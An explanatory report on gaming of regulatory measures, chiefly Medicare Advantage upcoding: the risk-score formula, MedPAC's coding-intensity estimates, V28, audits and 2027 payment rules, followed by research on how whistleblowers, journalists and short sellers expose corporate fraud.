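Averaging requires banks to calculate more figures, some of which are hard to produce daily. A bank knows its repo balance every evening, but it may value complex derivatives less often. Averaging can also reduce useful business, because a bank can no longer avoid the requirement by shrinking for a few days. Antonis Kotidis and Neeltje van Horen (2018) found in *Repo market functioning* that when the United Kingdom moved its leverage ratio from month-end figures to daily averages in 2017, dealers for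 whom the ratio was a tighter constraint cut back their repo business with small clients. Part of that reduction comes from the leverage requirement itself, which the banks had previously met in full only at month-end.

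## Medicare upcoding: recording patients as sicker

Using a daily average stops a bank from benefiting by looking safe on a single day, but it doesn't help when a firm can raise a measure all year by changing its records. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker patients, and it judges how sick they are from diagnoses the insurers report. Private insurers record considerably more diagnoses than doctors in the government-run part of Medicare do for similar people. Some of the extra diagnoses are false, but many are true, and Medicare can overpay for those too.

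### Why Medicare pays more for sicker patients

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. People can instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person and the insurer pays for the care. About 35 million people, or 55% of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC expects Medicare to pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026.

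If Medicare paid insurers $12,000 for every patient, they would make money on a patient who needed $3,000 of care and lose money on one who needed $30,000. An insurer could then profit by designing plans that deter sick people. Paying more for sicker patients reduces the incentive to do this. Michael Geruso, an economist who has studied how insurers exploit this system, told UT Austin (2015) that it still "solves a real problem".

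Medicare already had experience of paying by diagnosis. In 1983 it stopped reimbursing hospitals' costs and began paying a fixed amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. For many conditions, it paid more if the patient also had complications. Hospitals began to record more complications, and their patients soon looked sicker on paper. Part of the change was exaggeration, and part was better record-keeping, since hospitals had previously had little reason to list every condition.

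The designers of the system for private insurers knew about this risk. They wanted categories specific enough to "minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding", according to a 2004 passage that MedPAC quotes.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives each person in a private plan a risk score. A score of 1 means CMS expects the person to cost as much as the average person in traditional Medicare.

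risk score = (demographic factor + diagnosis coefficients) ÷ normalisation factor × (1 − coding adjustment)

payment = base rate × risk score

The demographic factor depends mainly on age and sex. CMS sorts the diagnoses that affect payment into groups of related conditions with similar treatment costs, and gives each group a coefficient. For a disease with several stages, such as chronic kidney disease, only the most severe recorded stage counts. The normalisation factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at about 1 as scores there drift upwards. The coding adjustment cuts all private insurers' scores by the same percentage, because these insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

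The base rate starts from the insurer's bid, the amount it says it needs to cover an average patient. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark tied to traditional Medicare's spending in the county. Almost every insurer bids below the benchmark and receives a rebate, typically 65 or 70% of the difference. The insurer must use the rebate for extra benefits, such as lower charges or hearing care, though part can go to administration and profit.

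For example, a woman aged 65 to 69 who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, has a demographic factor of 0.330. A coding guide from Banner Health Network lists current coefficients of 0.186 for severe obesity and 0.360 for heart failure with high blood pressure. For 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets the normalisation factor at 1.079 and the coding adjustment at 5.9%. The base rate of $12,000 a year used below is illustrative.

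| | Without heart failure | With heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic factor | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Severe obesity | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0.360 |
| Total | 0.516 | 0.876 |
| Divided by 1.079 | 0.478 | 0.812 |
| Less 5.9% | 0.450 | 0.764 |
| Yearly payment | $5,400 | $9,168 |

Recording heart failure is therefore worth $3,768 a year to the insurer. This is a typical amount. MedPAC found that the 20 most common diagnosis groups in private plans were worth between about $1,000 and $5,500 each, and $3,400 on average. The insurer will need the money for the patient's care if she has serious heart failure, but if her case is very mild, or she doesn't have it, the insurer can keep most of the money or spend it on benefits that attract more customers.

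CMS uses the diagnoses from one year to set payments for the next, so an insurer has to get even a lifelong condition recorded again every year. The diagnosis must come from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face meeting with a clinician, and the patient's medical record must support it. CMS doesn't see that record unless it does an audit.

### How insurers find more diagnoses

An insurer can search its data for conditions that nobody has recorded this year. A prescription for insulin, for instance, suggests diabetes. Some insurers then send the patient's doctor a form listing the suspected conditions and pay the doctor for completing it, or for each diagnosis the doctor confirms.

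Insurers can also give doctors a share of the gain. Many pay medical groups a percentage of the revenue that Medicare provides for each patient, so the group earns more when the patient's risk score rises. Others buy the medical group. A working paper that MedPAC cites followed patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. Their risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but they used no more care, and a separate measure of risk based on their prescriptions did not rise. This makes it unlikely that the patients had become sicker. MedPAC also points out that paying doctors a share of revenue gives them reasons to coordinate care and avoid waste, which a ban on such contracts would weaken.

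Another source is the health risk assessment, a check-up in which a clinician asks about a patient's conditions and needs. It may take place at an annual wellness visit or during a home visit, which the insurer usually arranges. An assessment can uncover a neglected illness, but it sometimes relies on patients' own reports and can produce a diagnosis that no doctor then treats.

Insurers also hire nurses and other staff to read medical charts for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. Some use artificial intelligence to choose the charts most likely to bring in money. Several lawsuits, some filed by whistleblowers, allege that insurers used these chart reviews to add diagnoses but not to check those they had already submitted.

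MedPAC counted the diagnosis groups that appeared only in a health risk assessment or only in a chart review, with no other record of a visit for that condition in the same year.

| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis groups with no other source, 2022 | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Resulting payments, 2023 | $15 billion | $24 billion |
| Average payment for each | about $2,600 | about $2,700 |

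MedPAC estimates the combined payments at $34 billion, about half of the effect of insurers' extra coding in 2023. The combined figure is less than the sum of the two, presumably because some diagnoses are counted in both. About 80% of the payments from assessments came from wellness visits, so home visits contributed less than their reputation suggests.

A missing treatment does not prove that a diagnosis was false. The patient may have had a stable condition that needed no care that year, or the insurer may have failed to send CMS the record of a visit. The patient may also have needed treatment and not received it. But risk scores are meant to predict the cost of care, so an untreated condition is a poor reason to pay an insurer more.

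### Three reasons Medicare can pay too much

Three hypothetical patients are in private Medicare plans. The first has mild kidney disease, which her insurer found in her chart but a doctor in traditional Medicare probably would not have listed. The second had a stroke five years ago, but his record lists a new one. The third has diabetes, which any doctor would have recorded, but he dislikes seeing doctors and costs far less than the average diabetic.

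Medicare may pay too much in all three cases. Recording the kidney disease is fuller coding, because the diagnosis is true. Recording the stroke is unsupported coding, the only one of the three problems that an audit of medical records can catch. The man with diabetes is an example of favourable selection, in which private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

Medicare overpays even for true diagnoses because CMS estimates its coefficients from traditional Medicare, where most doctors are paid by the procedure and have little reason to list every condition. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease that costs $3,000 a year to treat, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 60 of them. The cost of treating the other 40 is then counted as ordinary spending on the 940 people with no recorded diagnosis, which raises their average cost by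 $128. The coefficient for the disease therefore comes out at $2,872 instead of $3,000.

Under the formula, Medicare pays $300,000 towards the disease for those 1,000 people, which is exactly what the disease costs. If a private insurer covers the same people and records the disease for all 100 who have it, Medicare pays $415,000. Every diagnosis is correct, but Medicare pays twice for the 40 extra patients the insurer records, through the higher ordinary cost and through the coefficient.

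Insurers can therefore reasonably object when critics call all their extra coding fraudulent. Complete records may also help doctors treat patients. But Medicare does not need to prove fraud to justify lower payments, because fuller coding makes its formula inaccurate even when everyone is honest.

MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity" for the combined effect of fuller and unsupported coding on risk scores. Nobody knows how much of it is unsupported. The health department's inspector general audited types of diagnosis selected as especially likely to be wrong and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. Among new strokes that appeared on a single doctor's record and on no hospital record, 96% were unsupported. Most of these patients should have been coded as having a "history of stroke", which brings no extra payment. Because of how the auditors selected the diagnoses, these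 rates can't be applied to diagnoses in general.

### Geruso and Layton's county test

People in private plans and traditional Medicare may differ in health, so comparing the two groups' average risk scores does not show how much extra coding there is. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at everyone with Medicare in a county.

Suppose a county's average risk score would be 1 if everybody were in traditional Medicare. If healthy people move into private plans, the average among those left in traditional Medicare rises, but the average for the whole county remains 1. If private insurers' coding then raises the scores of the people they enrol by 10%, the county's average will be about 1.02 when 20% of the county is in private plans and about 1.04 when 40% is. A rise in the county's average as private plans grow is therefore a sign of coding, whichever patients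 the plans attract.

Geruso and Layton found such a rise, and declining health did not explain it. They estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The increase was largest where insurers and doctors were most closely integrated, as in plans that doctors own. They attribute this to delegation, since the insurer wants more diagnoses but only the doctor can make them. When they published an early version of the paper in 2015, UT Austin put the cost to Medicare at more than $2 billion a year.

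The method works only if the county's true health doesn't change for some other reason while private plans grow. It also cannot separate true diagnoses from false ones, because both raise the county's average. Later research using other methods has found similar or higher figures. MedPAC cites estimates of about 8% for 2014, 10% for 2016 and 17 to 19% for 2021.

### What MedPAC estimates for 2026

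MedPAC compares what Medicare pays private insurers with what the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Its March 2026 report puts the difference at 14%, or $76 billion.

| Source of the difference | Effect on payments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bids, benchmarks and quality bonuses | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity, after the coding adjustment | +$22 billion |
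| Total | +$76 billion |

Only part of the $76 billion is the cost of upcoding. Three quarters of it comes from favourable selection, which an insurer can benefit from without altering its records.

MedPAC estimates selection by comparing what people cost in traditional Medicare before they moved to a private plan with what their risk scores predicted. It then estimates how the gap would have changed in later years and applies the results to everyone in private plans. It found that people in private plans would have cost 9% less in traditional Medicare in 2023 than their risk scores predicted.

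To estimate coding intensity, MedPAC assumes that people of the same age and sex, with the same Medicaid status and living arrangements, are equally sick on average in private plans and traditional Medicare. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. The estimate is too high if private plans attract the sicker people within these groups, and too low if they attract the healthier ones. MedPAC found that adding further characteristics to the comparison made little difference.

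Laboratory data provide a partial check on the diagnoses insurers report. A 2025 study that MedPAC cites found that chronic kidney disease and obesity were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. But a different study found that insurers reported moderate kidney disease 56% more often and obesity 96% more often. Diabetes was in fact more common in private plans, so the assumption that the two groups are equally healthy does not hold for every disease.

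### The dispute over the estimate

Insurers have several objections. The Healthcare Leadership Council (HLC), which represents healthcare companies, complained that MedPAC's method for estimating selection leaves out 62% of people in private plans. Many of them joined a private plan as soon as they qualified for Medicare, so they have no earlier costs in traditional Medicare. MedPAC replies that two recent studies used such people's costs under their previous insurance and found even more favourable selection. This is a good answer, but the studies cover only people with certain kinds of earlier insurance.

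HLC also complained that MedPAC's newer method had doubled its estimates of coding intensity. MedPAC acknowledges changing its method but found that the old one gave much the same results once it accounted for more patient characteristics.

The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry lobby group, says that MedPAC relies on outdated data, a complaint it repeated in June 2026 (Better Medicare Alliance, 2026). MedPAC's revisions partly support this claim. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16% for that year. A year later it lowered the figure to 12%, mainly because new data showed that a change to the payment formula had a larger effect than MedPAC had expected and that coding was growing more slowly. The total excess fell from a projected 20% in 2025 to 14% in 2026.

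The most serious challenge comes from within the government, in an analysis by leaders of CMS that puts coding intensity at only 1.5 to 2%. The analysis is cited in *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the alliance. If that figure is comparable with the 4% that MedPAC finds after the coding adjustment, coding would cost $8 billion to $11 billion in 2026 rather than $22 billion. The larger estimate for selection would not change. The Congressional Budget Office, which has no stake in MedPAC's method, projects that Medicare will pay private insurers 5 to 10% more than traditional Medicare would cost, according to CRFB's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). The evidence that Medicare pays these insurers more is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much more.

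Insurers also argue that MedPAC ignores what patients get for the money. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* quotes a statement that the estimates do not "even attempt to capture the superior value of the program". Rebates do pay for an average of $2,660 a year in extra benefits and related costs for each Medicare Advantage member, and MedPAC says its estimate does not measure profit. But people in traditional Medicare help pay for those benefits without receiving them. MedPAC calculates that the extra payments add about $175 a year to everyone's Medicare premiums.

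On 22 September 2026, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates at the Better Medicare Alliance's own forum in Washington (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). The dispute had by then reached Congress. A scholar at the University of Southern California warned that a bill, the Apples to Apples Comparison Act, would undermine MedPAC's ability to do independent analysis (Millman, 2026, *Comments on the Apples to Apples Comparison Act of 2025*).

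### The same cut for every insurer

Congress has required CMS to reduce private insurers' risk scores since 2010. The cut was 3.4% at first and has been 5.9% since 2018. CMS may cut more but has not exceeded the legal minimum since Congress set one in 2014. MedPAC estimates that CMS would have needed a 9.3% cut in 2026 to offset the effect of coding on average.

The cut recovers money but gives an insurer almost no reason to record fewer diagnoses. The insurer loses 5.9% of its payments however many it records, so it still keeps 94.1% of the value of each one it adds. Heart failure in the example above is worth $3,768 a year instead of about $4,004. Coding intensity rose from 12% in 2020 to 17% in 2023 while the cut stayed the same. The cost remaining after the cut grew from $7 billion in 2018 to $38 billion in 2023.

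A uniform cut also penalises insurers that code modestly. In 2024, about half of the insurers, with 16% of the patients, lost more from the cut than they gained from coding. Eight others gave their patients risk scores more than 20% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare.

These differences affect competition between insurers. MedPAC gives an example of three plans that cover identical patients at a cost of $900 a month each.

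| Plan | Average risk score | Monthly rebate for extra benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality, ordinary coding | 0.97 | $15 |
| Ordinary quality, heavy coding | 1.03 | $52 |
| Top quality, ordinary coding | 0.97 | $49 |

A plan that codes heavily can offer slightly better benefits than the plan with the highest quality rating. Scott Sarran, a member of MedPAC, said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network. An insurer that disapproves of aggressive coding may lose customers if it refuses to do it.

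MedPAC has suggested grouping insurers by high, medium and low coding intensity and cutting each group's scores by a different amount. This would be fairer than a uniform cut and would give insurers near the edge of a group a reason to record fewer diagnoses, though those in the middle would have little reason to change.

### V28 and the diagnoses that insurers coded most

CMS took a more selective approach with V28, a new version of its diagnosis model, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026. It reviewed the conditions that private insurers recorded more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and removed more than 2,000 diagnosis codes from the formula, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. Angina was one of the conditions it dropped. In 2015, Geruso had similarly advised giving less weight to the conditions that insurers could manipulate most easily.

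CMS also changed how much it pays for some diagnoses. Private insurers had recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes with complications far more often. V28 gives all the diabetes groups the same coefficient, so an insurer gains nothing by recording diabetes with a complication instead of diabetes alone. But the insurer also gets nothing extra for a patient whose diabetes really is more serious, unless the complication counts as a separate condition.

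V28 had a large effect on payments. When MedPAC scored people's 2024 diagnoses with both models, coding intensity was about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. It fell by about 5 percentage points for insurers that had been between 5 and 10%, and by more than 11 points for those between 20 and 25%. The reduction also varied among insurers that had started at similar levels. Three that were all close to 15% under the old model were at 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

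MedPAC applied the two models to the same year's records, so this comparison does not show that insurers recorded fewer diagnoses. Measured with the old model, coding intensity still rose by 0.7 percentage points in 2024, more slowly than the average of 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023. V28 reduced the value of the extra diagnoses. It may also have discouraged insurers from looking for them, but the slowdown could equally reflect the end of the pandemic's disruption.

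With V28 fully in force, MedPAC projects coding intensity of 10% for 2026, or about 4% after the coding adjustment. This assumes that coding intensity keeps growing at its recent, slower rate. Insurers may instead learn which diagnoses still raise their payments. They seem to have done so before. After CMS removed some heavily coded diagnoses in 2014, coding intensity grew faster while CMS phased in the change.

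So far V28 has not reduced patients' benefits on average, although people often warn that payment cuts will do so. Insurers lowered their bids, and the average rebate reached a record $222 a month in 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, MedPAC analysts said that payments had fallen relative to traditional Medicare without affecting benefits or plan availability.

### Audits and the 2023 rule

V28 reduces the value of a diagnosis whether it is true or false. CMS audits medical records to recover money paid for false diagnoses. For payments up to 2017, it aimed to audit about 5% of insurers' contracts each year and checked the records of 201 patients per contract.

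The penalty was very small because CMS recovered only the overpayments it found in the sample. If an insurer was overpaid by an average of $500 for each of 40,000 patients, it owes $20 million, but CMS would recover only about $100,000 from a sample of 201 patients. The audits of payments for 2007 found overpayment rates well above 10% in most of the 37 contracts examined, yet CMS recovered only $13.7 million. It did no audits for the next three years. Preliminary results for 90 audits covering 2011 to 2013 showed that 71 of the contracts had been overpaid on balance.

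In February 2023, CMS issued a rule that would let it extrapolate the error rate from the sample to all the patients in the contract who were eligible for audit. The insurer in the example would then owe closer to the full $20 million. The rule applied to payments from 2018 onwards.

CMS also decided not to make an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare. It had planned one in 2012 because doctors' claims in traditional Medicare, which it uses to estimate the coefficients, also fall short of the same documentation standard. Insurers consider it unfair to price diagnoses from unaudited records and then demand repayment based on audited ones. Their objection has some logic, because if some people with a recorded diagnosis in traditional Medicare don't have the disease, their lower costs reduce the coefficient, and an insurer with perfect records would be underpaid for real cases.

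The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The court objected that CMS had given one reason for dropping the allowance when it proposed the rule and another when it adopted it, and that CMS had not properly discussed the costs to insurers that had relied on its earlier position. The decision left open whether CMS could extrapolate under a better-prepared rule. By March 2026, CMS had filed a notice of appeal but had not proposed a replacement.

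CMS has expanded its audits. In May 2025 it said it would audit every eligible contract each year, and it selected 355 contracts for its audit of 2019 payments, compared with 58 for 2018. But it now draws its samples mainly from the tenth of each insurer's patients whose scores are most likely to be wrong. This should find more errors per chart, but extrapolation, if the courts allow it, would cover only the patients in that tenth.

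There is little sign that the audits discouraged intensive coding before 2024. Coding intensity rose during years when insurers were unlikely to be audited and could expect to repay only a tiny part of their gains. Extrapolation might have changed that, but insurers have not faced it for long enough to tell.

### The 2027 payment rules

In January 2026, CMS proposed to raise payments to private insurers by only 0.09% for 2027. The proposal drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In April, CMS settled on an increase of 2.48%, or more than $13 billion. Most of the difference came from dropping a plan to re-estimate the risk-adjustment model's coefficients from newer data. CMS will keep using V28, whose coefficients are based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs, to give insurers more time to adjust.

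CMS did keep a restriction on chart reviews. From 2027, a diagnosis will no longer count if it comes from a chart review that the insurer has not linked to a visit. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates this will reduce payments by 1.53%, or about $8 billion. The restriction does not apply to patients who have just switched insurers. CMS also excluded diagnoses from audio-only appointments, but expects this to make no difference on average.

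Unlike the flat cut, this rule removes the whole reward for unlinked diagnoses, so insurers have a direct reason to stop searching for them. They can still be paid for diagnoses from linked chart reviews and from health risk assessments. Some may respond by finding a visit to attach the diagnosis to, but that would at least give auditors a specific record to check.

CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise insurers' risk scores by another 2.5% in 2027, which would more than cancel the new rule's saving in a single year. Since 2016, MedPAC has recommended going further. It would exclude diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments, use two years of records so that doctors in traditional Medicare have more chances to list a chronic condition, and then set the coding adjustment high enough to remove any remaining difference.

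The government may still revive the reforms it dropped. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, called Medicare Advantage a garden "vulnerable to weeds and overgrowth" at the forum where Navathe spoke. In *Oz*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) took his remarks as a sign that the administration was still interested in tougher oversight, although it had weakened or abandoned some of its largest proposals.

### Audits and settlements in 2026

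The inspector general has continued to audit individual plans, and in September 2026 released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, which belong to the two largest insurers in Medicare Advantage. The office found that both plans had often exaggerated how sick their members were and had together been overpaid almost $180 million over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). These audits check for unsupported diagnoses, so an insurer could pass one and still have a high coding intensity if its records supported every diagnosis it had added.

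Medical groups that receive a share of an insurer's revenue have the same reason as the insurer to add diagnoses. The Villages Health, which ran primary care clinics for a large retirement community in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement over its coding of Medicare Advantage patients. That is three times the amount in the two September audits, and about 40 times what CMS recovered from its audits of 37 insurance contracts for 2007.

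## How insiders, journalists, short sellers and outside testers found the gaming

Outsiders have exposed much of the gaming that supervisors missed, although government auditors can find false diagnoses by reading medical records. University engineers measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road, and newspapers reported on the London Whale before his bank's supervisor understood the trades. Some of these outsiders could see things the supervisor could not, and others looked harder because they had more to gain.

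### Who exposes large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of deceiving them, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find who had set off the events that exposed the alleged fraud. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the energy company Enron, although the press usually calls an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower.

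The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) lists who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
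| Auditors | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The SEC, which polices American securities markets, and the companies' auditors together exposed less than a fifth of these frauds. Journalists did better in large cases, and their share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the resulting fines and settlements.

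Access to evidence and the prospect of a reward both seem to affect who exposes fraud. Employees come across evidence at work, while outsiders have to search for it. In healthcare, where the government is a large customer and pays people who report fraud against it, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries.

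The exact shares depend on judgement. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company were unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out. An employee may also have tipped off a journalist who then got the credit. An earlier version of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) put employees at 19% and auditors at 14%.

Selection is a more serious problem, because the sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed. Short sellers exposed about 22 of them, which could be nearly all the frauds visible in published accounts or only a small fraction. The sample also depends on shareholders suing, which they usually do after a share price falls. Understating risk to hold less capital may make a bank's shareholders richer, so the sample would miss much of the gaming in banking and Medicare.

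### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators looked at them more closely, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to be discovered.

Suppose a share F of all companies is committing fraud. In normal times the chance of exposure is d, and under the extra scrutiny it is s. If Andersen's clients had been neither more nor less honest than other companies, then

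frauds exposed at other companies ÷ frauds exposed at Andersen's clients = (d × F) / (s × F) = d / s,

with both counts expressed as a share of the companies in each group. The unknown F cancels out. Since s cannot be greater than 1, d cannot be greater than this ratio.

The researchers conclude that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If some frauds at Andersen's former clients went undetected despite the extra scrutiny, the true share that comes to light is lower. But if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, the method would overstate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere.

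### An insider's case against UnitedHealth

An employee can see what a company knew, which is often the hardest thing for a supervisor to establish. Benjamin Poehling was a director of finance at UnitedHealth Group, the largest private insurer in Medicare Advantage. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Whistleblower case against UnitedHealth shouldn't proceed*, he sued the company in March 2011. The suit stayed secret while the Justice Department investigated, and the department took it over in 2017.

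The case concerns chart reviews, in which UnitedHealth paid coders to look for extra diagnoses in patients' records. The coders sometimes failed to find a diagnosis that a doctor had already reported. The government alleges that UnitedHealth added the new diagnoses but did nothing about the ones its coders could not find. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments* puts the payments from chart reviews at $7.2 billion between 2009 and 2016. The government says it would have paid $2.1 billion less if the company had deleted the unsupported diagnoses.

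*Special Master's Report and Recommendation Regarding Motion for Summary Judgment* (Segal, 2025) sets out the two sides' disagreement over what a coder's failure to find a diagnosis proves. The government said that UnitedHealth had evidence of overpayments from its own review and "buried its head in the sand". An insurer that identifies an overpayment has 60 days to return it. UnitedHealth replied that its coders did not know which diagnoses the doctors had reported and were not checking them. It said a coder might have missed a diagnosis because of bad handwriting, lost pages or lack of time. It added that the government was disputing 28 million diagnosis codes and had not reviewed any patient's chart.

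Suzanne Segal, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to advise it, recommended in March 2025 that UnitedHealth win without a trial. She found no evidence that the disputed codes were invalid, and noted that Medicare's own audits had found support for about 89% of the company's codes.

The coders' results still have some value despite that audit figure. Suppose 11% of all codes are unsupported, and coders never find support for those but also miss 10% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 codes, they would fail to find 110 unsupported codes and 89 valid ones, so 55% of the codes they did not find would be unsupported. If they missed 30% of the valid codes, the share would fall to 29%. Either share would give an honest insurer reason to check those codes again. An insider had revealed the practice, but to measure its effect the government still needed a sample of charts showing how often the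 coders were mistaken.

In April 2025, the Justice Department asked the court to reject Segal's report. The judge had not ruled when UnitedHealth Group (2026) described the case in a quarterly filing, 15 years after Poehling sued.

Insiders can also raise questions that outsiders have almost no way to check. In 2025, a JPMorgan employee made a still unproven allegation about the bank's use of netting under the capital rules. Netting means offsetting what two parties owe each other. If a hedge fund owes a bank €100 million on one contract and the bank owes the fund €90 million on another, the bank may count an exposure of only €10 million. But if the fund went bankrupt and a court did not allow the offset, the bank could have to pay the €90 million and recover little of the €100 million. The reported exposure therefore depends on the contracts and on legal advice in the bank's files. An employee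 may have read these documents but may also have misunderstood them, so a supervisor would have to examine them before drawing any conclusion.

### What whistleblowers are paid

Poehling filed a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue in the government's name over fraud against it. The whistleblower receives 15 to 30% of the money recovered, which would be at least $315 million on $2.1 billion, but gets nothing if the suit fails, however long it took.

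Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act rose from $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). By April 2026, whistleblowers had filed more than 780 new suits in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In June 2026, two health assessment firms and the founder of one of them settled for $56.5 million over whistleblowers' allegations that they had given Medicare insurers false diagnoses, according to Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits*.

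Under the SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, a whistleblower gives the agency information but cannot sue in its place. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10 to 30% of what it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says the agency reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Another whistleblower saved the staff considerable time but received nothing because the SEC did not collect any money.

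The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. By August 2026, the SEC had awarded $88 million for fiscal year 2026. These totals are a poor measure of how much fraud people report, because a few cases account for much of the money. One whistleblower received $279 million of the 2023 total.

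### The constitutional challenge to private suits

Whistleblowers may lose the right to sue under the False Claims Act. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, used it to accuse medical groups and insurers of exaggerating the illnesses of Medicare Advantage patients. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed her suit, ruling that someone who enforces federal law for the government is an officer of the United States and must be appointed by the president or another authorised official.

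On 1 September 2026, an appeals court reversed that decision. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026) explains that the court found a whistleblower is not an officer because a whistleblower does not hold a continuing position established by law. But the judge must now consider two other objections, based on the Constitution's Vesting and Take Care clauses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). These clauses give the president the executive power and the duty to see that the laws are carried out. Opponents of private suits argue that a whistleblower exercises executive power without answering to the president. Supporters reply that the government can take over a suit or ask a court to dismiss it.

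Two other appeals courts are considering similar challenges, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues (2026) note that three sitting Supreme Court justices have expressed strong doubts about whistleblower suits. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the Justice Department could still sue companies itself, but whistleblowers could no longer pursue cases the department had declined.

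### Journalists and Medicare's own records

A major story can make a reporter's career, even though the newspaper doesn't receive a share of the money it helps to recover. Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely to move to a better job than other journalists at the same publication. This gives reporters a reason to pursue large frauds, but much less reason to check a small company's accounts.

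In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of billions of Medicare records. It found that private insurers had made hundreds of thousands of questionable diagnoses between 2018 and 2021 that brought them extra payments. Some patients were recorded as having a deadly disease such as AIDS but received no treatment for it. Others were listed with conditions they could not have had. One retired accountant's record listed diabetic cataracts, which could add about $2,700 a year to her insurer's payment, but her own doctor said she did not have diabetes. The Fiscal Times reports that the newspaper put the extra payments at about $50 billion.

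The reporters used the government's own data, obtained under a research agreement, so Medicare could have run the same analysis. DistilINFO quotes one of them as saying that the data covered every Medicare and Medicaid claim over 12 years. The reporters also looked up individual patients and asked them and their doctors about the diagnoses, which identified specific errors behind the statistical pattern.

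The insurer Humana called the newspaper's analysis "flawed and misleading", according to Moneywise. Humana said its own records showed that more of the patients it had diagnosed with HIV during home visits were receiving treatment than the newspaper had found. More than a dozen experts told the newspaper that its method was sound, but a lack of treatment is weaker evidence of a false diagnosis than a doctor's statement that the patient never had the disease.

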